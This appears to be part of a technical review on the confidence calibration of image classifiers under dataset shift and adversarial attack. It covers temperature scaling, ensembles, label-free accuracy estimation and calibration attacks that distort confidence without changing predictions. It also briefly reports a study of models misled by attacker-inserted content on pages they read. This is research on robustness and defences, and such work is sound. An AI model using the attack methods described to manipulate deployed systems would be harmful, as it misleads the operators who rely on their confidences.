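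In a two-class task, confidence depends only on the size of the gap $g$ between the two logits:

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|g|}}$$

With two classes, a gap of 8 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.9997, a gap of 4 gives 0.98 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88, so halving a large gap barely changes the confidence. The prediction depends only on which logit is larger. Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 clean images right, all with a gap of 8. A blur then shrinks the gap to 4 on 700 of them and puts the wrong class ahead by 4 on the other 300. Accuracy drops from 100% to 70%, but mean confidence drops only from 0.9997 to 0.98.

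Ordinary training tends to produce large gaps. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the log loss by raising the confidence. In one of their runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the log loss on the test images got worse. Training also includes few images like those in a severe corruption test, so nothing forces the gap to shrink in step with accuracy on such images.

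Another limitation of the softmax is that it divides all the probability among the known classes even when none of them applies. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) gave images of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, and most of the methods they tried produced confident predictions.

### Temperature scaling

The most common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

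$$p_k(T)=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For the earlier logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the confidence in "cat" is 0.66 at $T=1$, 0.50 at $T=2$ and 0.86 at $T=0.5$. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy and the confusion matrix don't change. A tester who saved only probabilities can use the logarithms of those probabilities in place of the logits, because the two differ by a constant that cancels in the softmax.

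To fit $T$, the developer takes labeled images that the network did not train on and chooses the value with the lowest average log loss. This is a search over a single number with no false minima, and Guo and colleagues report that ten steps are enough. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the condition that the best temperature satisfies:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,\text{true}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{ik}(T)\,z_{ik}$$

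The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is what that average would be if each class were the true one with the probability the classifier gives it. Temperature scaling makes the two sides equal on the held-out images. Under corruption the left side usually falls further than the right, so the temperature fitted on those images no longer makes them equal.

On clean data, this simple method works very well. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 0.055 to 0.019. They assumed that the held-out and test images come from the same source, and that assumption does not hold in a robustness test.

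### The first large comparisons

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether classifiers that are well calibrated on clean data stay calibrated when the data shifts. They compared seven methods, including an unmodified network, temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles. Their dropout method averages the probabilities from many runs of one network, with random parts switched off in each run. Their ensembles average the probabilities of ten networks that start training from different random values. They applied 16 types of corruption, each at five intensities, to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also used Criteo, a set of 37 million records of whether people clicked on an advertisement, and simulated shift by replacing some of the categories in each record with random ones.

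The table gives the ECE in the median test condition and at the upper quartile, which a quarter of the conditions exceeded:

| Data | ECE | Unmodified | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
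| Criteo | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Criteo | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

On the image data, temperature scaling still helped, but much less in the harder conditions. It reduced the median ECE on CIFAR-10 by about 60% and the upper quartile by less than 40%. On Criteo, calibration was worse with temperature scaling than without it. Ensembles did best on badly corrupted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the width of a single network did not produce a similar gain, so the ensembles' advantage does not come from size alone.

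An ensemble becomes less confident about an image when its members disagree, which may explain why it holds up better. If two networks give "cat" a probability of 0.95 and a third gives it 0.05, the average is 0.65. When corruption makes the networks disagree more often, the ensemble's confidence falls even if each network is as confident as before, an adjustment that one fixed temperature can't make. But ensembles are not always better calibrated. On Criteo, their ECE was about the same as the unmodified network's, although their median Brier score was better (0.366 against 0.385).

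Two years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found a more encouraging trend in tests of 180 models from 16 families on 79 datasets. The datasets were clean ImageNet, the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong). Calibration still worsened as corruption became more severe, but more slowly for two newer kinds of network, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, than for older ones. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

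The two studies differ on whether calibration on clean data predicts calibration under shift. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that it usually does not, whereas the later paper found that the model families best calibrated on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on the shifted sets. Ovadia and colleagues mostly kept the network the same and changed the method of estimating uncertainty, while the later paper compared networks with different designs and training. A low ECE on clean data is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration under shift if it was achieved by recalibration than if the model family has it without recalibration.

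### Why calibration error can fall under shift

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the trend had since changed. It compared three designs published in 2022 or 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer). On clean ImageNet, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated because they were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their confidences implied. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence was about 0.77.

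They then tested the models on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet, 95 of them from an extended ImageNet-C with 19 corruptions at five severities. As in earlier studies, the older models' ECE rose with severity, but the newer models' ECE fell. On ImageNetV2, the newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on clean ImageNet, while the older models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. On the much harder ImageNet-A, the newer models' ECE stayed roughly stable, and ConvNeXt's improved slightly.

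Signed confidence gaps show how this can happen. The following figures are invented, with clean values for the newer classifier close to ConvNeXt's:

| Test condition | Older: accuracy | Older: mean confidence | Older: signed gap | Newer: accuracy | Newer: mean confidence | Newer: signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.82 | 0.86 | +0.04 | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 |
| Moderate corruption | 0.72 | 0.82 | +0.10 | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
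| Severe corruption | 0.52 | 0.72 | +0.20 | 0.62 | 0.65 | +0.03 |

If each classifier errs in the same direction at all confidence levels within a condition, the ECE is the size of the signed gap. The older classifier's ECE then rises from 0.04 to 0.20, while the newer one's falls from 0.09 to 0.03. But both signed gaps move toward overconfidence, by 0.16 for the older classifier and 0.12 for the newer one. The newer classifier's gap starts below zero, so the shift first cancels its underconfidence. Under more severe corruption, its ECE would rise.

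*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* had already reported this in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, and tested the explanation directly. These models were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell as corruption increased. After temperature scaling on clean images removed the underconfidence, their ECE rose with severity, as it did for every other family.

The paper traces the underconfidence to label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the true class from a probability of 1 to slightly less. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.05, the targets are 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others. In further tests, networks trained with label smoothing had the lowest ECE before recalibration, but the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling, networks trained without label smoothing were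 better calibrated at every severity.

Cancellation explains only part of the newer models' advantage in Hekler and colleagues' tests. Their reliability diagrams show that the newer models also moved less toward overconfidence than the older ones. Even after recalibration removed most of the initial underconfidence, the newer models had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift. A tester can separate the two effects by reporting both the ECE in each condition and how far the signed gap moves from its clean value.

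The fall in ECE also disappeared on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on four medical datasets and then applied 15 corruptions to one of them, a set of skin lesion photographs. ECE rose with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers conclude that the pattern on ImageNet comes from how the models were trained, especially the extensive pretraining on similar images, and not from the architecture. A model with a stable ECE on ImageNet-C may therefore lose that stability after fine-tuning.

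### When recalibration makes things worse

On clean images, temperature scaling corrected the underconfidence, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. Under severe corruption, however, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. The other three recalibration methods that Hekler and colleagues tried also raised EVA's ECE at these severities.

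In the invented example, recalibration has to raise the newer classifier's mean confidence by 0.09 to correct it on clean data. If we assume for simplicity that it adds the same amount in every condition, the signed gaps change from −0.09, −0.04 and +0.03 to 0.00, +0.05 and +0.12. Recalibration therefore removes the gap on clean images but quadruples it under severe corruption.

Whether temperature scaling helps under shift therefore depends on the direction of the correction. An overconfident classifier gets a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence. Shifted data usually require a larger correction in the same direction, so temperature scaling tends to help, but not enough. This matches the results for ResNet and the Vision Transformer, which improved on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, though less on ImageNet-A. An underconfident classifier gets a temperature below 1, which raises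 its confidence and adds to the overconfidence that a severe shift causes.

A fitted temperature below 1 is a warning sign that recalibration may do harm under shift, but it doesn't guarantee it. Recalibration greatly improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNetV2, where the shift was too small to eliminate its underconfidence, but worsened it on ImageNet-A. EVA's calibration got worse even on ImageNetV2. The fitted temperature and the signed gap before and after recalibration are therefore worth reporting for each test condition.

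More flexible methods don't solve the problem. On clean ImageNet, isotonic regression and spline calibration, which can adjust different confidence levels by different amounts, gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling. Their advantage shrank as corruption increased, and at severity 5, temperature scaling was better for the Vision Transformer. All these methods learn the relationship between confidence and accuracy from clean images, so learning it in more detail helps little once that relationship has changed.

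### Natural shifts: eight tasks and 420 models

Most of this evidence comes from ImageNet and its artificial corruptions. The broadest test of natural shifts is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, which trained 420 models on eight tasks. Four of the tasks are medical: mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from a different source, retinal photographs from other countries, and tissue slides stained at other hospitals. The others include photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, and drawings and paintings of objects that the models had learned from photographs. The study compared five training methods and ten recalibration methods.

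Fine-tuning from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data, gave the most consistent gain in calibration under shift. The fine-tuned models were substantially better calibrated than models trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method the researchers used. A comparison of two Vision Transformers of the same size, one pretrained and one trained from scratch, indicated that the benefit came from pretraining rather than size.

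This seems to conflict with *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which found that the amount of pretraining made no consistent difference. One ResNet-based model had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. However, those figures are for clean ImageNet after temperature scaling, and even 1.3 million images is a large pretraining set. Having some pretraining may matter more than how much, particularly for medical tasks with far fewer images of their own.

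Ensembles of three models were also better calibrated under shift than single models, with or without recalibration. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave lower calibration error on shifted data, whereas applying it to the averaged probabilities gave lower calibration error on clean data in five of the tasks. Scaling after averaging tunes the ensemble's overall confidence to clean images, which removes some of the underconfidence that is useful on shifted data.

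The researchers added photographs unrelated to the task, showing textures such as fabric and stone, to the held-out images for recalibration, and gave each texture the target "all classes equally likely". More surprisingly, this improved calibration under shift for single models on all eight tasks, even the medical ones. A texture set about a tenth the size of the held-out set worked well in most cases. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

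The formula for temperature scaling suggests an explanation. The log loss on a texture image is lowest when the probabilities are equal, which requires an infinitely high temperature. Adding textures can therefore only raise the fitted $T$, which lowers the confidence on every image. This helps under shift, where most classifiers are overconfident, but it can make them underconfident on clean data. The study did find higher calibration error on clean data for several tasks, sometimes substantially higher. Temperature scaling with textures moves the point where the signed gap is zero from clean data to some degree of shift, but it can't make a classifier better at recognizing which images are difficult.

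The results for ensembles fit this explanation. Adding textures often worsened their calibration on shifted data, including on the retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, and worsened it even more on clean data. Averaging had already lowered the ensembles' confidence, so lowering it further probably made it too low.

The same trade-off appeared when the researchers instead changed the training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization, which penalizes very confident predictions. Without recalibration, models trained from scratch this way had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them their ECE was half that of standard training. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than standard training. This agrees with the earlier finding that label smoothing mostly changes the average level of confidence.

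The better option depends on where people will use the classifier. If nearly all inputs will resemble the training data, worse calibration on clean images probably outweighs the gain. If a hospital is about to install the classifier on an unfamiliar scanner, underconfidence on the old scanner may be acceptable. The test should include enough images from both conditions. One of the mammography scanners supplied only 498 images, few enough for chance alone to raise the ECE noticeably.

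### Estimating accuracy without labels

After deployment, operators often have no labels with which to check accuracy. A calibrated classifier offers a way around this, because its mean confidence equals its expected accuracy. Let $r$ be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Calibration means that the average of $r$ among predictions with confidence $c$ is $c$, so

$$\text{accuracy}=\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[c]$$

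If a classifier's mean confidence on 10,000 unlabeled images is 0.9, about 9,000 of its predictions should be right. The error of this estimate is, by definition, the signed confidence gap. Reporting the signed gap for fog or a new camera therefore also shows how wrong a label-free estimate would have been in that condition.

Under shift, mean confidence usually overestimates accuracy. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* cites a finding by Guillory and colleagues that confidence-based estimates of accuracy get worse under natural shift, and *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many recalibration methods fail to keep confidence and accuracy aligned under such shift. In the invented table, the older classifier's mean confidence under severe corruption is 72%, but its accuracy is 52%.

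A simple correction subtracts the drop in mean confidence from the known clean accuracy. For the older classifier this gives 0.82 − 0.14 = 0.68, which is closer but still 16 points too high. For the newer one it gives 0.86 − 0.12 = 0.74, which is further from the true accuracy of 0.62 than the uncorrected estimate of 0.65. The correction assumes that the signed gap stays at its clean value, but the gap changed for both classifiers.

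Another method, average thresholded confidence, uses labeled clean data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the accuracy on that data. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of predictions above the same threshold. The confidences no longer need to be calibrated, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that the estimate can still be badly off when a shift changes the relationship between confidence and errors.

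A single correction for all classes can also mislead when some classes are rare. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that networks trained on such data tend to be overconfident when predicting common classes and underconfident when predicting rare ones. One temperature can correct the average confidence while leaving it wrong for both groups. Their tool, MOVAL, fits separate parameters for each class and combines several confidence scores. Over 6,572 test settings in six tasks, it reduced the estimation error for real-world classification by 43% compared with earlier methods. It still learns its corrections from labeled data from the original source, so it depends on those corrections remaining roughly valid.

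No method can avoid such an assumption. Two hospitals could send a classifier identical scans but use different criteria for diagnosing the disease. The classifier's predictions and confidences would be the same for both, but its accuracy would differ. The radar paper makes the general point that unlabeled data and a model's outputs don't determine its accuracy without further constraints on the new data. A few hundred labeled images from the new source are therefore more useful than a refined estimate, and they are enough to detect a signed gap of a few points.

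### Stated and internal confidence in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images in words. A user can ask it to state its confidence as a number, or a developer can read the probabilities it gave to the words or word parts of its answer. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) compared these two measures of confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which are small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. Each model had to identify the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options. Ferdous repeated the test under 18 further conditions, using six kinds of degradation, such as motion blur, glare and low light, at three severities each.

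Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. This did little harm under most degradations, because the model was still nearly always right. In the most severe low light, however, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing among four options would give, while its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its internal confidence by 0.06. The ECE was 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.61 for internal confidence, so neither was a useful warning that the model had failed. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42% in the same condition. It rarely stated its confidence, giving a usable number in only one of five trial attempts.

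Under milder degradation, internal confidence was better than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ferdous measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For Qwen2-VL on clean images, the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence. But the model was 99% accurate on 100 images, so the 0.92 mainly reflects where its one wrong answer ranked. The conditions with seven or eight errors are better evidence. Under severe motion blur, the AUROC was 0.57 for stated confidence and 0.96 for internal confidence. After severe loss of resolution, the values were 0.50 and 0.95.

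In the most severe low light, which produced 78 errors, the advantage disappeared. The AUROC was 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.62 for internal confidence, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. SmolVLM's internal confidence scored 0.54 there, close to chance. The title's claim that such models know when they are wrong therefore holds only while the images are reasonably clear. With two models, one dataset and about 100 images per condition, the exact values are uncertain.

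Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, with the same result as for EVA. A temperature of 0.5, fitted on clean images, reduced the clean ECE from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised the ECE in the most severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous explains that rescaling a nearly constant confidence can't add information, which is true but doesn't explain why the ECE got worse. The model was underconfident on clean images, with a confidence of about 0.90 and an accuracy of 99%, so the fitted temperature was below 1, which raises confidence. In the most severe low light, it raised the confidence from 0.87 to about 0.98. That is 0.76 above the accuracy of 22%, almost exactly the measured ECE.

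When very dark images are likely, Ferdous recommends checking each image's brightness and quality before passing it to the model. This check does not depend on the model's confidence, which was least informative in the condition where the model made the most errors.

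## Confidence under adversarial attack

An attacker can make a classifier predict the wrong class, or change only its confidence in the prediction. Robust accuracy depends only on whether predictions are correct, so the second kind of attack doesn't change it, however misleading the confidences become.

### Attacks that change the prediction

Early work on attacks already described confident errors. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, cite it among the papers that found wrong predictions with high confidence. The method computes the gradient of the log loss $\mathcal{L}$ for each pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would increase the loss. It then moves every value by the full budget in the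 harmful direction:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\bigr)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD), now a standard attack, takes many smaller steps of size $\eta$ and clips the image back to the budget after each one. In the notation of Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, a step is

$$x_t=\text{clip}\bigl(x_{t-1}+\eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L}(x_{t-1},y)),\;x_0-\varepsilon,\;x_0+\varepsilon\bigr)$$

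Neither formula includes a rule to stop once the prediction is wrong. In a two-class task, if the wrong class leads by a logit gap of $g$, the log loss is $\ln(1+e^{g})$, which is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 4.02 at a gap of 4 and 8.00 at a gap of 8. PGD can therefore keep increasing the loss after the prediction has changed. Confidence in the wrong class rises with the gap, so the attack tends to end with very confident errors.

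Other attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes, or search for the smallest change to the input that will change it. The misclassified inputs they produce lie close to the boundary between two classes, where the classifier's confidence is low. Two attacks can therefore produce the same robust accuracy but very different confidences, so reported confidence under attack means little unless the tester names the attack and its stopping rule.

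Grabinski and colleagues found that confidence was a much worse guide to correctness under PGD than under Squares, an attack that makes random changes until the prediction flips. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, was 0.90 on clean images, 0.83 under Squares and 0.09 under PGD. A value that far below 0.5 means the wrong predictions were usually the more confident ones. Standard networks get very few PGD images right, so the exact PGD figure is uncertain, but a second network showed the same pattern (0.93, 0.91 and 0.28).

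The same effect appears outside image classification. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that choose an action after reading a page where an attacker has inserted misleading content. One model's accuracy fell from 95% to 37% whether the attacker planted a false conclusion or false evidence. Its mean confidence was 83% with the false conclusion and 76% with the false evidence, so the signed confidence gaps were 47 and 39 points, respectively.

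An attack can also target the confidences directly. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) attacked the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes. The attack exposed poor performance in a model that had seemed robust to standard attacks.

Calibration figures from AutoAttack need particular care because its four attacks have different objectives, so the mean confidence of the errors depends partly on which attack succeeded first. Attack software may also return the unaltered image when an attack fails. The saved file then combines attacked images that the classifier got wrong with clean images that it got right, so the ECE computed from it does not measure calibration on either clean or attacked images.

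### What adversarial training does to confidence

Adversarial training, the most common defense, attacks the training images and teaches the network to classify the results correctly. For network parameters $\theta$, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Bigr]$$

For each batch of images, the inner step searches for the change that raises the loss most, usually with a few iterations of projected gradient descent (PGD). The outer step then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

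Grabinski and colleagues compared each of 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with a normally trained network of the same architecture. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the standard networks were highly confident in both their right and their wrong predictions. The robust networks were less confident in both, with a better ratio of confidence in right predictions to confidence in wrong ones. Under PGD attack, the standard networks were often more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust networks' confidence still helped to identify errors.

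The paper concludes that robust models are less overconfident, but it uses the word for the mean confidence on wrong predictions, $o$. The shortfall from full confidence on right predictions, $u$, is its measure of underconfidence. With accuracy $a$, the signed confidence gap is

$$\text{mean confidence}-a=(1-a)\,o-a\,u$$

A model can therefore have a low $o$ and still be badly calibrated. If it is 90% accurate, with a mean confidence of 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong, its signed gap is −0.32.

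One table in the paper gives a mean ECE on clean images of 0.67 for the standard CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The 0.67 cannot be an ordinary ECE, which is at most $(1-a)o+au$, where $a$ is accuracy, $o$ is mean confidence on wrong predictions, and $u$ is one minus mean confidence on right predictions. At 95% accuracy, typical of these networks, an ECE of 0.67 would require a mean confidence of at most 0.35 on right predictions, but the paper's plots show high confidence. Its definition of ECE includes an adjustable exponent whose value it does not give. An exponent of 1 gives the usual ECE, while a very large one gives the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any confidence level, which could plausibly be 0.67. The comparison of confidence on right and wrong predictions does not depend on this table.

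Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that adversarially trained networks were worse calibrated on clean images than standard ones. With equal-size groups, the ECE was 0.207 for the adversarially trained network and 0.031 for the standard one on CIFAR-10, and 0.090 and 0.037 on ImageNet. When the researchers altered the images to raise the adversarially trained networks' confidence in their predicted classes, the ECE fell to 0.119 on CIFAR-10 and 0.009 on ImageNet, which shows that these networks had been mainly underconfident.

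The two papers are compatible if adversarial training lowers confidence on both clean and attacked images. It would do so probably because the network learns confidences suited to attacked images, which it often misclassifies. One CIFAR-10 model in Grabinski and colleagues' collection has 92% accuracy on clean images and 67% under AutoAttack. An average confidence of 0.67 would match its accuracy on the attacked images but be 25 points too low on the clean ones. The real shortfall should be smaller, since confidence is usually higher on clean images.

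The advantage of robust models was less clear under Squares, which was not part of their training. On the CIFAR datasets, standard networks were at least as accurate as robust ones under this attack, and on average their confidence revealed errors about as well. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust models overfit the attacks they train on. The confidence result could also be due to the stopping rule. Squares stops when the prediction flips, so its errors should have low confidence in either type of network. The accuracy result is weak evidence that standard networks are robust, because the same networks score 0% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, where the paper included only five robust models, Squares reduced a standard ResNet-50 to 11% accuracy, while the robust models kept between 42% and 61%.

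The robust CIFAR-10 models were also less confident in their errors on corrupted images. But when the corruption changed an image's colors or contrast, as fog does, their confidence separated right from wrong predictions less well than the standard networks' did.

### Clean images that are easy to attack

An attack can help find badly calibrated predictions even on unaltered images. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest change to each test image that would flip the prediction. They sorted the images by the size of this change, divided them into ten equal sets, and compared confidence with accuracy on the original images in each set.

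On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, mean confidence exceeded accuracy in every set. The gap was generally larger for images that were easier to attack, and ECE was close to zero for those that were hardest to attack. However, the most easily attacked tenth of ImageNet was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger training set and less overfitting may explain this exception. Predictions for easily attacked images also varied more between five separately trained copies of a network.

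These images lie near a boundary between classes, where a calibrated network would have low confidence. The networks' confidence fell on these images, but their accuracy fell further. Qin and colleagues used this finding to improve label smoothing, by lowering the training target more for images that are easy to attack. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average ECE was 0.167 with ordinary training, 0.101 with uniform smoothing and 0.064 with the new method. An ensemble of five ordinary networks did about as well as the new method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (0.065) and better on corrupted ImageNet images (0.042 against 0.069).

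### Attacks that change only confidence

A calibration attack changes an image so that the predicted class stays the same but the confidence moves. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested several versions:

- An underconfidence attack lowers confidence on every image.
- An overconfidence attack raises it on every image.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers it on images the classifier gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong.
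- A random confidence attack moves each image toward a randomly chosen confidence.

Their main method needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It tries random square patches of changed pixels and keeps a patch only if it moves the confidence in the desired direction without changing the prediction. The maximum miscalibration attack also requires the true labels, which an attacker may not have. They allowed up to 1,000 tries per image and limited changes to 0.05 in the maximum norm, or about 13/255, which is larger than the 8/255 limit common on RobustBench.

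The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on 500 test images from each of three datasets: CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

| | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after | 0.881 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| ECE before the attack | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| ECE, underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.361 | 0.396 |
| ECE, overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
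| ECE, maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Mean confidence before the attack | 0.916 | 0.936 | 0.980 |
| Mean confidence, overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.998 |

On CIFAR-100, the maximum miscalibration attack raised the expected calibration error (ECE) to nearly 12 times its original value while accuracy stayed at 88.1%. The attack needed about 42 queries or fewer for half the images.

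There is a limit to how high an attack can push the ECE without changing any predictions. Let $q$ be the accuracy, $K$ the number of classes, and $r_i$ equal 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. ECE averages the differences $r_i-c_i$ within each group before taking absolute values, so it cannot exceed the average of $|r_i-c_i|$ over single predictions. For a wrong prediction, this difference is at most 1. For a right one it is at most $1-1/K$, because the largest of $K$ probabilities that sum to one is at least $1/K$. Therefore

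$$\text{ECE}\le q\left(1-\frac1K\right)+(1-q)=1-\frac{q}{K}$$

An attack reaches the limit if all correct predictions have a confidence of $1/K$ and all wrong ones have a confidence of 1. The limit is 0.55 for two classes and 90% accuracy, and 0.99 for the CIFAR-100 network.

Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.606 and this limit to the number of tries they allowed. The attack's objective probably contributes too. To lower confidence, the attack reduces the difference between the scores of the predicted class and the second-highest class, and stops when they are almost equal. If only one other class is likely, the attack stops at a confidence near 0.5, far above the theoretical minimum of 0.01. If correct predictions had a confidence of 0.5 and wrong ones a confidence of 1, the ECE would be 0.56, close to the measured 0.606.

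### Why ECE can miss an overconfidence attack

If an attack raises every confidence to 1, all predictions fall into one group and the ECE is $1-q$, where $q$ is the accuracy. This is small for an accurate classifier, even though it now makes every error with full confidence. For the CIFAR-100 network, $1-q$ is 0.119, close to the measured ECE of 0.124. Emde and colleagues' version of the attack gave a standard ImageNet network an ECE of 0.237 at both budgets they tried, which matches $1-q$ for an accuracy of about 76%.

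An attack can even lower the ECE if the classifier starts out underconfident, as shift can. On Caltech-101, the attack changed the signed gap from −0.030 to +0.026, and the ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.028. Obadinma and colleagues found the same for Vision Transformers on all three of their datasets.

The confidence on errors shows the damage. As in the earlier example of classifiers A and B, the overall averages set a minimum for its mean:

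$$\frac{\text{mean confidence}-q}{1-q}$$

After the attack, this is about 0.76 for Caltech-101 and 0.97 for CIFAR-100. A tester should therefore report the mean confidence on right and wrong predictions separately for each attack, along with the ECE. Anyone who plans to reject low-confidence inputs needs these figures more than the ECE.

Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. Obadinma and colleagues' attack on the ResNet-50, starting from CIFAR-100 images with a confidence near 0.9, needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by about as much. The softmax helps to explain the difference. In a two-class task, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.2. The gap must shrink to 1.4 to lower confidence to 0.8, but it must grow to 4.6 to raise confidence to 0.99, a change three times as large.

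Attack detectors also worked less well on calibration attacks. On CIFAR-100, three detectors had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for the ordinary version of the random-patch attack, but 0.55 to 0.89 for the maximum miscalibration version. Calibration attacks often need smaller changes to an image because they don't have to move it across a class boundary.

Researchers have since extended these attacks to other models. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) studies graph neural networks, which classify items in a network partly by their connections. Even tiny changes to a graph often flip the prediction, so the paper calls for algorithms designed to avoid flipping it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) changes a model's confidence while keeping its whole written answer identical. None of the confidence measures it tests remain both informative and robust.

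### Defenses and their limits

Obadinma and colleagues tested recalibration and defense methods against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Spline calibration | 0.876 | 0.020 | 0.681 |
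| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

The recalibration methods improved calibration on clean inputs but gave no protection against the attack. Adversarial training helped somewhat but lowered accuracy by nine points. Calibration changed much less under attack for three of the strongest CIFAR-100 models on RobustBench. Their ECE was 0.21 to 0.25 after the attack, but it was already 0.14 to 0.19 before it, and the models were only 62% to 69% accurate.

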